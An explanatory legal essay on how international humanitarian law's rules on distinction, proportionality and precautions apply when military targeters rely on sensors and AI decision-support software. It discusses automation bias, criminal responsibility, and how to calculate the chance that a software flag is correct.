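# Targeting technology and human judgement under international humanitarian law: better perception and the risk of automation bias

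## What a targeter must judge, and what automation bias is

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It restricts whom and what they may attack, limits the civilian harm they may cause, and requires them to check their targets before attacking. Armed forces apply these rules during targeting, which means choosing people and objects to attack and matching a weapon or other means to each. A targeter is anyone whose judgement shapes an attack, including the intelligence analyst, the targeting officer, the legal adviser, the commander and the person who releases the weapon.

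Targeters learn much of what they know about a target from machines, and increasingly from decision-support systems. These are software that gathers, analyses or ranks information, or recommends an action, for a person who makes the decision. Good sensors and software can correct a targeter's mistakes about the facts, but they can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants and so to check it less. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, and that AI should support their judgement rather than impair or replace it.

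### A planned strike

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting by joint forces, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describe much the same six phases: objectives, target development, analysis of weapons and their effects, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. The phases often overlap. A hypothetical target is a two-storey building at the edge of a town that an armed group may be using to store weapons.

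The commander begins by setting objectives, here to cut the group's supply of arms, and giving guidance on priorities and on the criteria an identification must meet. Intelligence analysts then use intercepted calls, informants and overhead imagery to study the supply network as a system and look for the parts whose loss would disrupt it most. One analyst sees trucks arrive at the building by night, connects an intercepted call with the address, and judges that the building is an arms store. She nominates it for development as a target and opens an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal material on it. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, which uses a similar example, the evidence in the folder should establish that a building is an insurgent cache and not a general store full of civilians.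 The Pentagon's manual on target development acknowledges that carelessness at this stage can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies (Aftergood 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

Some nominations then go to the intelligence agencies for vetting, which checks whether the analyst has described the building's function correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional and reserve it for targets that staff could easily mischaracterise or that may serve civilians as well as fighters, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The agencies' reply clarifies how uncertain the target is, but it does not bind the commander, who still bears the risk of the strike.

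Legal review is part of validation. In NATO's process, the commander or a delegate chairs a target validation board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board considers whether the building fits the commander's objectives, whether an attack would comply with IHL and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force), and whether the sources behind the folder are credible. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. If the building passes, it goes on a list of validated targets, sometimes with a restriction such as a ban on a certain munition. Under NATO doctrine, labelling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and a legal assessment must precede every engagement, even after validation.

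A component of the force, such as the air component, then nominates the building for attack in a given period. Weapons specialists work out which munition would destroy the arms inside, and certified staff estimate the collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property) for each option. The commander considers these estimates and approves or refuses the strike. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's rules, he may not decide "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", nor on casualty estimates alone. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set in advance, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

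Days may have passed by the time an aircraft takes off, so the crew and their controllers have to watch for changes, such as a family that has moved in upstairs or a market that has opened next door. They also need positive identification, which for NATO means reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective. After a strike, analysts assess the damage to the target and its surroundings. NATO's assessment also includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties.

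This is a good deal of checking, but the checks are only partly independent because everyone after the analyst works largely from her folder. If she misread the call, or entered a software label as though somebody had confirmed it, a lawyer who reads only the folder is unlikely to find the mistake.

### A strike decided in minutes

Suppose instead that a drone crew over the same town sees men lifting long tubes onto a pickup truck. Nobody has a target folder on the truck, and it may be gone in fifteen minutes. Forces handle such cases through dynamic targeting, which is for targets that appear, or come within reach, too late for the planned cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the first three, the crew detects the truck, establishes its position and identity, and keeps it in view. In the "target" step, staff check the truck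 against the law and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon, and an authorised officer approves the attack.

Dynamic targeting requires the same general standard of diligence as a planned strike, though staff may know the target in less detail. They need only enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the find and fix steps almost at once, with a much shorter approval process. NATO recognises an even faster category, combat engagement, for actions too immediate for planned or dynamic targeting.

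IHL is the same in all of these cases, but the number of people who look at the evidence shrinks, and so does the time each has. While the truck's engine is running, one officer may have to decide whether the tubes are rockets or drainpipes, count the bystanders and weigh the harm to them.

An operation can also combine the slow and fast methods. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe one in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. A task force had identified and tracked a target through intercepted signals, human sources and imagery, and had used radio broadcasts and posters to keep friendly civilians away from the area. When the target appeared outside a remote village on the night of 16 September, the force used fresh imagery to assess the likely collateral damage and cleared a gunship to fire. By the military's own account, the strike killed eight enemy personnel. The force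 had identified the target in advance, but it still had to establish that night where the target was and who else was nearby.

### The rules on attack

The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times. Article 51(2) forbids attacks on civilians, and Article 51(3) withdraws that protection only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution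 to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must also treat that person as one. Article 52(3) applies more narrowly, to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that they make no effective contribution to military action. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

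Proportionality limits the harm that an attack on a lawful target may do to civilians. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the legality of an attack depends on what could have been foreseen, even if the attack kills more civilians than that or, by luck, none.

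Article 57 sets out precautions in attack. It demands constant care to spare civilians, and places three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack":

- to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is a military one and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it;
- to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
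- to refrain from launching an attack that would break the rule of proportionality.

Article 57(2)(b) adds that an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The wording does not limit this duty to those who plan or decide on attacks, so a pilot who sees children in the courtyard is also bound by it. The attacker must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least (Article 57(3)).

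How much a targeter must check depends largely on the word "feasible", which the article does not define. NATO takes it to mean practicable or practically possible, considering all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, and using all the information reasonably available. Another hour of surveillance over the suspected weapons store is feasible if a drone is free and the arms are staying where they are, but may not be if the drone is the only one protecting a patrol under fire. A force with a good sensor overhead can check more than a force without one, so what the standard requires varies with equipment. Lawyers disagree about whether a check by software counts towards the duty to verify.

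The ICRC (2020) describes the proportionality rule's prohibition on excessive harm as absolute and not subject to feasibility. A commander who has done every check he could and still expects excessive harm must not attack.

Many states accept the Protocol as a treaty, but several with active armed forces do not. The encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These countries are still bound by customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law treats the rules on attacks, including the principle of distinction, as both treaty and customary law, in wars between states and in civil wars. The ICRC takes the same view of proportionality and precautions,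 Rules 14 and 15 in its study of customary law, and holds that they bind every party to a conflict. The presumptions in cases of doubt are less settled as custom, and the United States has disputed them.

### Why these are judgements about context

A man walking along a road with a rifle could be a fighter on his way to a position, in which case the other side may attack him. He could be a watchman guarding a shop, which makes him a civilian even though he is armed. Or he could be a fighter giving himself up. Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that he is surrendering.

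A camera may record much the same image in all three cases. The cases differ in which group the man belongs to, what he is doing there and what he is about to do. A targeter has to infer these from context, such as the checkpoint he left, the people he is with, local habits of carrying arms and the time of day. A better camera often helps, for instance by revealing a white cloth tied to the barrel, but the targeter would still need to know that shopkeepers in this town hire armed guards.

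Objects raise the same difficulty, and their status can change over time. A school that fighters use as a depot can be a military objective, but it may stop being one when they leave, so an accurate target folder can become wrong within months. A power line or a bridge may serve both an army and a town. NATO requires commanders to classify such dual-use objects in good faith on the information available to them and then, if the object is a military objective, to apply the proportionality test separately.

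That test requires comparing things that have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people are in a building and how far the blast will reach. But the value of destroying the weapons inside depends on the commander's plan, and is greater just before an offensive that those weapons would supply than after a ceasefire. Two conscientious commanders with the same figures may therefore reach different answers. The targeter must also judge whether he still has any doubt about the man with the rifle and whether one more check is feasible.

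### What a tool may do for a targeter

Some tools show the targeter things he would otherwise miss and leave him to interpret them. A thermal camera reveals people in the dark, and a common map puts the feeds of several drones on one screen.

Other tools interpret what the sensors show. Aided target recognition software marks or labels possible targets in sensor data for a person to assess. It may put a box round the pickup truck with the words "rocket launcher", so the targeter receives a conclusion along with the picture. Some of these tools also make forecasts, such as where an enemy column will be in an hour.

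A tool may also recommend an action, by nominating the weapons store for attack, ranking it above other targets or proposing a munition. Such a recommendation can contain hidden answers to questions that the law requires a person to answer. A high ranking may mean that the software found strong evidence, or that someone gave this class of target a heavy weight when building the software.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, similarly divide systems into those that describe, predict or recommend, though one product may do all three. They count filtering and flagging as description. The boundary is least secure here, because selecting which of a thousand video clips an analyst watches already involves interpreting them. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a tool that prioritises targets influences which ones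 its user sees at all.

They also trace where such tools enter the targeting cycle. Using them to set overall objectives remains largely an aspiration. In target development, systems reportedly generate lists of people whose behaviour patterns correlate with those of known suspects, and some commentators propose software to improve estimates of collateral damage. During execution, tools can track targets and suggest available weapons, and afterwards they can help assess the damage.

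An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so a false identification can lead directly to a death. With a decision-support system, as Blanchard and Bruun stress, a false output causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. Some equipment can work either way. Operators of the American Patriot air-defence system, for example, can fire it themselves or set it to engage automatically. When a system only supports decisions, the person using it is the safeguard, but Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, doubt that this safeguard is always effective. They argue that tools which supposedly only assist are now part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

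### Automation bias and its counterparts

Blanchard and Bruun, following Ingvild Bode, who studies human-machine interaction in war, define automation bias as placing more trust in the outputs of automated systems than in one's own critical deliberation. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it includes justified trust, such as an analyst's trust in a laser rangefinder over her own eye. The fault is trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants and therefore failing to check its output. A targeting officer shows automation bias when he approves a list of nominated targets after only glancing at each, because the software usually seems right, although nobody has tested it in the city where he is using it.

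Automation bias can produce two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. An analyst who is waiting for the software to warn of civilians might miss children crossing the yard in plain view because no warning appears. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, often despite contrary evidence. An officer might order a strike on a vehicle labelled "rocket launcher" even though the video shows villagers filling buckets from its tank.

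A mistake of either kind does not by itself prove bias. If a machine is right in 99 cases out of 100, even a careful user will be misled in the remaining one, and may have had good reason to rely on it. A correct result does not prove that bias was absent either, because an officer who approves everything unread will be right whenever the machine is. Establishing bias requires knowing how reliable the machine was in those conditions and which checks the person skipped.

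The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, a commander may dismiss an accurate warning that a house is full of people because it looks empty to him. This can kill civilians as readily as automation bias can, and training officers simply to distrust software may replace one error with the other.

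Calibrated reliance means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the present conditions warrants. For example, an analyst might accept a vehicle classifier's labels in open desert at noon, where it has proved dependable in tests, but check every label herself in a crowded town at dusk, where it has not.

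## Legal arguments about relying on machine output

Whether a targeter may rely on a machine depends partly on the question she uses it to answer. A sensor can record some of the facts behind a lawful attack, such as a person's presence in a room or a truck's movement since morning. Others, such as whether a man is taking a direct part in hostilities, require interpretation. Most legal questions involve both kinds of fact.

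| Legal question | What sensors and software can supply | What a person has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Is this civilian taking a direct part in hostilities? | He is carrying a crate from a house to a truck. | Whether he is moving munitions for an armed group, and whether that counts as direct participation |
| Is this fighter surrendering? | His hands are up and his rifle is on the ground. | Whether he means to give himself up |
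| Is this building a military objective? | Trucks arrive full at night and leave empty. | Whether the building contributes effectively to military action, and what its destruction would gain now |
| How much civilian harm should the attacker expect? | Eleven people are inside, and the blast would reach the next house. | Whether the count is complete, and how many of the eleven are civilians |
| What is the military advantage? | The building holds about forty rockets. | What losing them would do to the enemy's plans |
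| Would the harm be excessive? | Only the figures above | The whole comparison |
| Is another check feasible? | A drone is twenty minutes away. | Whether the wait would cost too much |

The middle column is less certain than it looks, because a count of eleven people from a thermal camera is itself an inference and may miss people behind thick walls. Software can also address questions in the right-hand column, for instance by estimating the probability that a man belongs to an armed group. The more important difference is how anyone could discover an error. Soldiers who enter the building can count the people and open the crate, but no inspection would show whether eleven deaths were excessive. Developers therefore have no correct answers on which to train or test software for that question, and could at best test whether it agrees with certain commanders.

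Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, make a similar distinction. They argue that AI performs well when people can turn a goal into a mathematical problem, such as which weapon to use or where to position forces, but that the contextual evaluations in IHL do not convert into formulas. Choosing a weapon is only partly a mathematical problem, though. Software can compute which bomb will collapse a wall with the least fragmentation, but somebody has to decide how much extra risk to the aircrew to accept for a smaller blast.

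### Precautions at each stage of verification

Lawyers who discuss software and the duty to verify targets usually concentrate on how much time the operator at the end of the process has, what she knows and whether she trusts the machine too much. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, looks mainly for precautions that a force can take at other points in the process. He divides verification into legal qualification (which people or objects the law allows the force to attack), classification (whether a particular person or object is among them), and identification or location (whether the person now at a certain spot is the one the force classified).

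He argues that the duty covers every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill a civilian. A force might study a factory carefully, correctly conclude that it is a military objective, and then order its pilots to bomb from so high up that they cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby. In the Kosovo war, the failure was one of identification when NATO attacked the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

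This argument relies on the purpose of Article 57 and fits its wording less easily. The article binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That may not include an engineer who chose the software's settings a year earlier, but it more clearly includes a commander who adopts the software for a campaign and could ask how it works.

At the stage of legal qualification, a force can consider targets individually, such as a named bridge, or as a class, such as all active members of an armed group who are not wounded, captured or surrendering. A mistake about a class applies to every member. If lawyers wrongly count a movement's tax clerks as fighters, software that identifies tax clerks with perfect accuracy will only lead to more unlawful attacks. Wolf sees few signs that states intend to use AI at this stage, so the usual precautions apply, namely gathering enough information and applying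 the law to it carefully.

The force then chooses a classification method. Soldiers may judge people as they meet them, analysts may work through files by hand, or software may propose classifications for analysts to confirm. The precaution is to find out which method misclassifies the fewest civilians as targets, and to prefer it where military considerations allow. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should do worse. The force can compare the methods only if it has measured its analysts' errors as well as the software's.

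It must also choose the features by which to classify people. Some features make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Others are proxies, which tend to accompany those features. A soldier is a target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, so his uniform is only a proxy, though usually an excellent one. When fighters wear no uniform, software may combine many weak proxies, such as frequent changes of phone or address. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten proxies in a set has a 90 per cent chance of being a target, and a person who shows only eight has perhaps a 70 per cent chance.

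The basic precaution with proxies is to measure how often they mislead. Wolf considers that using them may amount to an indiscriminate attack if they mislead extremely often and operators do not catch the mistakes. Such an attack is unlawful whatever the drawbacks of the alternatives. If the errors are less frequent or operators catch them, the force still has to consider whether it can feasibly find better features or demand a closer match. Demanding a closer match can miss targets. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 99 per cent of the people who fully fit a profile are targets, but half of all targets do not fully fit it. Relaxing the profile would find more fighters but also put more civilians on the list.

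He defines the false positive rate as the share of non-targets whom a method wrongly marks, but his worked examples use the share of marked people who are not targets. Where fighters are few, a method can wrongly mark only one civilian in a hundred and still produce a list made up mostly of civilians. A commander deciding whether to trust a name on the list therefore needs to know what share of the people on it are not targets.

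Once the software is in use, engineers can still correct faults that make it misapply its criteria, and an operator can review its proposals. The operator may check some of the same data and ask whether the result seems right, which takes time and some understanding of the system, or may consider evidence that the software did not use. According to disputed press reports, Israeli operators checked only that each person nominated by a system called Lavender was male. This check would remove a woman from the list but not a male civilian such as a teacher. Wolf describes the operator as both a remedy for the machine's bias and, through automation bias, a source of further error. He suggests careful selection and training of operators, reasonable working hours and enough time for each target as precautions.

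Soldiers who see an enemy in uniform classify and locate him at the same time. When software classifies a man from records, the force still has to find him, and may use different tools to do so, such as facial recognition or a trace on his phone, which his brother may be carrying. The precautions are similar to those for classification: knowing how often the tool is wrong, requiring a closer match, and having a person look for errors. Wolf points out that established targeting procedures do not separate classification from identification, because a force has typically needed only one of them for any given target. Staff used to those procedures might treat a man as verified once his name is on the list, before anyone has established who is in the house to be attacked.

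### Feasibility, and whether a force must use technology

All these precautions are required only where feasible. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit, chiefly the civilians it would spare, outweighs its military disadvantages in time, staff, risk to troops or missed targets. He does not equate this with the proportionality test, but someone still has to weigh the benefit against the disadvantages. Suppose a slower version of a program would halve its errors. If 20 in every 100 people it nominates are civilians, the change would take 10 civilians off the list per 100 nominations, but if only 1 in 100 is a civilian, it would take off 1 per 200. The law could therefore require the delay for the less accurate program but not for the more accurate one.

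This reading is awkward when tools produce many targets, because a force could plead that thorough review is not feasible under a workload it created itself. Spending ten more minutes on each name takes less than an hour a week for five names, but more than eighty hours for five hundred. Article 57 does not oblige a force to attack everything its software nominates, however, and a commander who is short of reviewers can attack fewer targets. In judging whether thorough review is feasible, the commander may fairly count only the military loss from attacking fewer.

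The feasibility standard can also require commanders to use technology. A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). It stated, in a passage Wolf quotes, that a commander must direct his forces to "use available technical means to properly identify targets". The committee was not a court, but its view follows naturally from a duty to do everything feasible. If a drone with a thermal camera is already overhead and the commander has two hours to spare, bombing a house without looking at the video would be hard to defend. The duty covers only "available" means, so it would not oblige a poor army to buy drones.

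Whether a force must use software that interprets images is a harder question than whether it must use a camera. A force would need evidence that the software outperforms the existing method in similar conditions, without making the other checks worse, before using it could become a duty. If the evidence shows the opposite, the duty to verify may rule out relying on it. The case for compulsory use is perhaps strongest for a dependable tool that finds civilians, because the commander need only look again after an alert, although frequent false alarms would increase the burden.

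### The case that tools help a force comply

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that appropriately designed and used tools may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Such tools can gather information from open sources online about where civilians are, and can help weapons specialists choose a munition that would harm fewer of them. The submission also concludes from the duty of constant care that armed forces should consider building tools specifically to protect civilians, for instance to track population movements or recognise a protective emblem.

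Zhou and Greipl also propose software that helps engineers map how parts of a town's infrastructure connect. With such a map, a commander might foresee that bombing an electricity substation would stop the water pumps. They think such protective tools are largely absent, and doubt that militaries are investing enough in the data that machine learning needs. They warn that no tool can fix a targeting policy that itself breaches IHL, and that a tool would apply such a policy faster and more widely.

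The legal case for optimism about targeting technology is that proportionality and precautions both depend on what a commander can reasonably learn before an attack. A commander who learns that a cellar is full of people can act on it. But this argument concerns what good tools could do. It supports the view that a force may use such tools and has some reason to develop them, but it does not establish that the tools now in service reduce civilian harm.

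### The case that tools displace judgement

The ICRC accepts such tools only as support for people, who must make the legal determinations themselves. It is concerned that automation bias, which it considers particularly pronounced under stress, could turn a targeter into a "human rubber stamp" who attacks based on the output alone. The law requires the targeter to consider all the information reasonably available, not just the output. An officer who reads a casualty estimate, questions the count and weighs it against the objective is using the tool as support, but one who approves whatever the screen shows in green has left the decision to the tool, even though his name is on the order.

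Some lawyers object in principle to software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. They distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully, which leave more to the person applying them. Proportionality is closer to a standard. A commander has to decide which features of the attack matter, put a value on human lives and on a military gain, and answer for the result. The program compares the attack with patterns in past data. A commander who simply adopts its recommendation has not made the assessment the law demands, even if he would have reached the same answer. On this view, the law regulates how people decide as well as how many civilians die, so a program that produced better results than commanders would still not be enough.

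A related argument draws on administrative law, under which officials with discretion must exercise it in each case and may not bind themselves in advance. Writing decisions about future attacks into software looks like binding oneself in this way. The argument is strongest against autonomous weapons, because with decision-support software a person can still exercise discretion before each attack if they have the time and information to do so.

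*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes these tools as the latest step in a longer movement towards numbers in targeting, which *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) traces back to the Vietnam War. Her chief example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without asking a higher command. The United States and some of its allies have used it. Formally, the value determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid deciding by numbers alone. Dorsey worries that staff will come to treat anything below the value as acceptable. Five expected deaths might be excessive in an attack on one rifleman but not in an attack on a missile battery that is shelling a city, so no single figure can be right for both.

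She also expects commanders to anchor on the first estimate. A commander who has seen "3 civilians" on the screen may revise the figure too little when new video shows a crowd. Officers who routinely accept recommendations may in time lose the skill to assess an attack without them. These are psychological predictions, and legal argument cannot establish whether they are true.

One reply is that commanders have always relied on other people's reports, and the law has never required them to inspect every building themselves. A machine's output could then be one more report. Wolf cites a similar argument from Israel, that critics of its systems should look at the whole targeting process, in which officers verify targets as they would without the software.

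The comparison between programs and human sources holds up to a point. A commander can ask an analyst how she knows something, and she can admit that she was guessing, whereas many programs produce a score without reasons. A flaw in one program may also recur in every target folder that draws on it, and Zhou and Greipl warn that errors can compound when several systems feed a single decision. However, a well-tested program, unlike most informants, has a known error rate, so relying on it could be more reasonable than relying on a paid informant of unknown honesty.

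Numerical estimates also have some advantages. A commander who has to write down how many deaths he expects cannot dismiss them as "some", and investigators can later compare his estimate with the outcome. States that favour military AI also tend to place human judgement earlier in the process. In 2023 the United States and six allies proposed rules for autonomous weapons under which a person would still judge proportionality, but would have to consider which civilians may be present while the weapon operates and how well it performs.

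These replies work much better for tools that supply facts than for a program that recommends whether to judge the expected civilian harm excessive. Nobody can measure the error rate of such a program, because there are no correct answers to compare its recommendations with, so a commander would have no basis for deciding how far to rely on it.

### When reliance is reasonable

A targeter who is wrong about the facts has not necessarily broken IHL, since the test is what a reasonable commander would have made of the information available. For proportionality, the usual question is whether an alert and adequately informed attacker, making sensible use of what they could learn, could have foreseen excessive civilian harm. A targeter who sincerely believes a machine's output must therefore also have good grounds for believing it and have done the feasible checks.

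Suppose software labels a vehicle as a mobile rocket launcher. The tool has done well in tests on similar terrain, the video is consistent with the label, rockets have just hit a nearby base, and the officer has forty seconds to decide whether to attack. If she attacks and the vehicle turns out to be a drilling rig, her mistake was probably honest and reasonable. Now suppose the vehicle has stood in a village for two days, nobody has tested the tool in villages, a drone is free, and a patrol has reported that a charity is drilling wells there. If she attacks on the strength of the label alone, she has failed to verify the target, even though she may believe the label just as sincerely.

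What an officer knew about a targeting tool also affects whether it was reasonable for her to rely on it. If her superiors told her that it was 95 per cent accurate but not that all the tests took place in open desert, her reliance may be reasonable while theirs is not. The state may then be responsible for inadequate precautions even though she acted reasonably in approving the strike.

Pressure does not always excuse an officer for trusting a machine's output. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, recalls the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose early-warning system reported incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not respond with force. The law can expect officers to ask whether an alarm makes sense, even if it can hardly require all of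 them to judge as well as Petrov did.

Automation bias also complicates the standard of reasonableness. Coco cites studies that found the bias in experts, such as airline pilots, as well as in non-experts. If trained officers commonly trust machine output too much, a standard based on the average officer would excuse the bias. The better comparison is with a commander trained in how the tool fails.

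### What automation bias does to criminal responsibility

A state can breach IHL without anyone being guilty of a war crime, because criminal liability also depends on the accused's state of mind. Automation bias often helps the defence on this point. Coco writes about operators who approve, or fail to stop, an attack by an autonomous weapon. An officer who approves a target nominated by software is in much the same position, though it is easier to argue that she directed the attack.

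The Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge. To commit the war crime of attacking civilians, a person must mean to make them the object of the attack, and so must at least be aware that they are there. An operator who believes the label "military vehicle" on a family's car lacks that awareness. Judges may infer intent from the circumstances, including the indiscriminate nature of an attack, but not once they accept that the operator believed the machine. One proposal is to count wilful blindness as knowledge, which would cover an operator who strongly suspected the car was civilian and avoided the video so as not to find out. According to Coco, no ICC case has endorsed this, and intent might still be missing. The proposal would also not cover ordinary automation bias, in which the operator suspects nothing.

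The more completely automation bias displaces the judgement that IHL demands, the harder it is to prove the war crime of causing clearly excessive civilian harm. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which set out what a prosecutor must prove, require the accused to have made the value judgement about excessiveness himself. An officer who considered the expected deaths, found them clearly excessive and attacked anyway meets this requirement. Coco concludes that an officer who let a recommendation replace his own thinking probably does not, because he never made the judgement.

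Recklessness is a broader basis for guilt. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I treats it as sufficient for the grave breach of attacking civilians, and defines it as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. The ICTY followed this approach in several cases, including Stanislav Galić's. An operator could be reckless if she knew that the software often confused farm vehicles with launchers and approved the strike anyway. Recklessness in this sense requires seeing the risk, so it would not cover an operator who had no doubts. A briefing on the tool's known errors, or a low-confidence warning on the screen, would make it harder for her to claim that she had no doubts.

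A defendant would present all this as a mistake of fact. Before the ICC, such a mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may treat an absurd belief as a sign that the defendant never held it. This differs markedly from the standard of the reasonable commander. The officer who ignored the patrol's report about the wells may have breached the duty to verify and still have a complete defence to the war crime. The mistake must also make a legal difference, so an operator who meant to kill one civilian and killed another has no defence.

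The typical case of automation bias, in which the operator should have noticed a risk and did not, amounts to negligence. States can criminalise negligence in their domestic war crimes law. In English law, negligence is conduct below the standard of a reasonable person, while the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, requires a gross deviation from that standard. Automation bias would not excuse an operator charged with such an offence, though it would explain the failure.

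Prosecutors might instead charge superiors who let their operators approve targets without checking them. Command responsibility ordinarily requires that subordinates committed a crime, and operators who lacked the necessary state of mind may not have committed one. A minority of scholars would treat the machine's own unlawful act as the crime, but Coco finds no support for this in practice or case law.

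He suggests that lawmakers consider liability for negligence, or even strict liability, with lower sentences than for deliberate crimes. One reason is that people who expect to answer for their decisions may check the machine's output more carefully, though he acknowledges that the evidence is disputed. If only operators could commit the offence, it would fall on people who may have had two minutes for each target because someone else set that pace. Lawmakers would have to word it to cover the officers who set the pace, or who put the software into use without testing it.

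## How much a machine's recommendation should count: the arithmetic

Whether it is reasonable to rely on a recommendation depends partly on how likely it is to be right. But developers usually measure how their software performs on people or objects whose status they already know. The chance that a particular recommendation is right has to be calculated from those results. The worked examples use invented numbers.

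### From test results to the chance that a flag is right

Suppose that software examines the phone and travel records of 100,000 people in a city, 2,000 of whom are fighters, and flags those it classifies as fighters. Four terms describe how it does:

- The true-positive rate is the share of fighters whom it flags, here 90 per cent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of civilians whom it flags, here 10 per cent.
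- The base rate is the share of fighters among everyone it examines, here 2 per cent.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are fighters.

The software flags 1,800 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so only 15.5 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. It classifies nine civilians in ten correctly, but the city has 49 civilians for every fighter, so the civilians it misclassifies far outnumber the fighters. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would flag 980 civilians, and about 65 per cent of the people flagged would be fighters, but roughly one in three would still be a civilian.

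Bayes' rule gives the result for any combination of rates:

positive predictive value = (base rate × true-positive rate) ÷ [(base rate × true-positive rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

In a shorter form of the rule, the officer multiplies the odds that the person is a fighter by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 90 divided by 10, or 9. The odds are 2 to 98 before the flag and 18 to 98 after it, which is again a probability of 15.5 per cent. The flag is good evidence, since it raises the probability that the man is a fighter almost eightfold, but he is still probably a civilian. If a patrol's report had already put the odds at even, the same flag would raise the probability to 90 per cent. This calculation is valid only if the software had not used the patrol's report, because otherwise the officer would be counting the same evidence twice.

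With a true-positive rate of 90 per cent, the share of right flags depends on the base rate as follows.

| Fighters among those examined | Right flags, if the software flags 10% of civilians | Right flags, if it flags 1% of civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 65% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

In a trial where half the vehicles are rocket launchers, the share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers can be very high, but it can fall sharply in a town where only one vehicle in 500 is a launcher. In war nobody knows the exact proportion of launchers (the base rate), and it can fall overnight when a unit withdraws.

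Most people get this calculation wrong. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* cites a meta-analysis in which only 4 per cent of participants worked out the predictive value correctly. According to *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, medical students and professionals often confuse this value with the true-positive rate and ignore how common the disease is. The problem is easier to solve by counting people, as in the city example, than by multiplying percentages.

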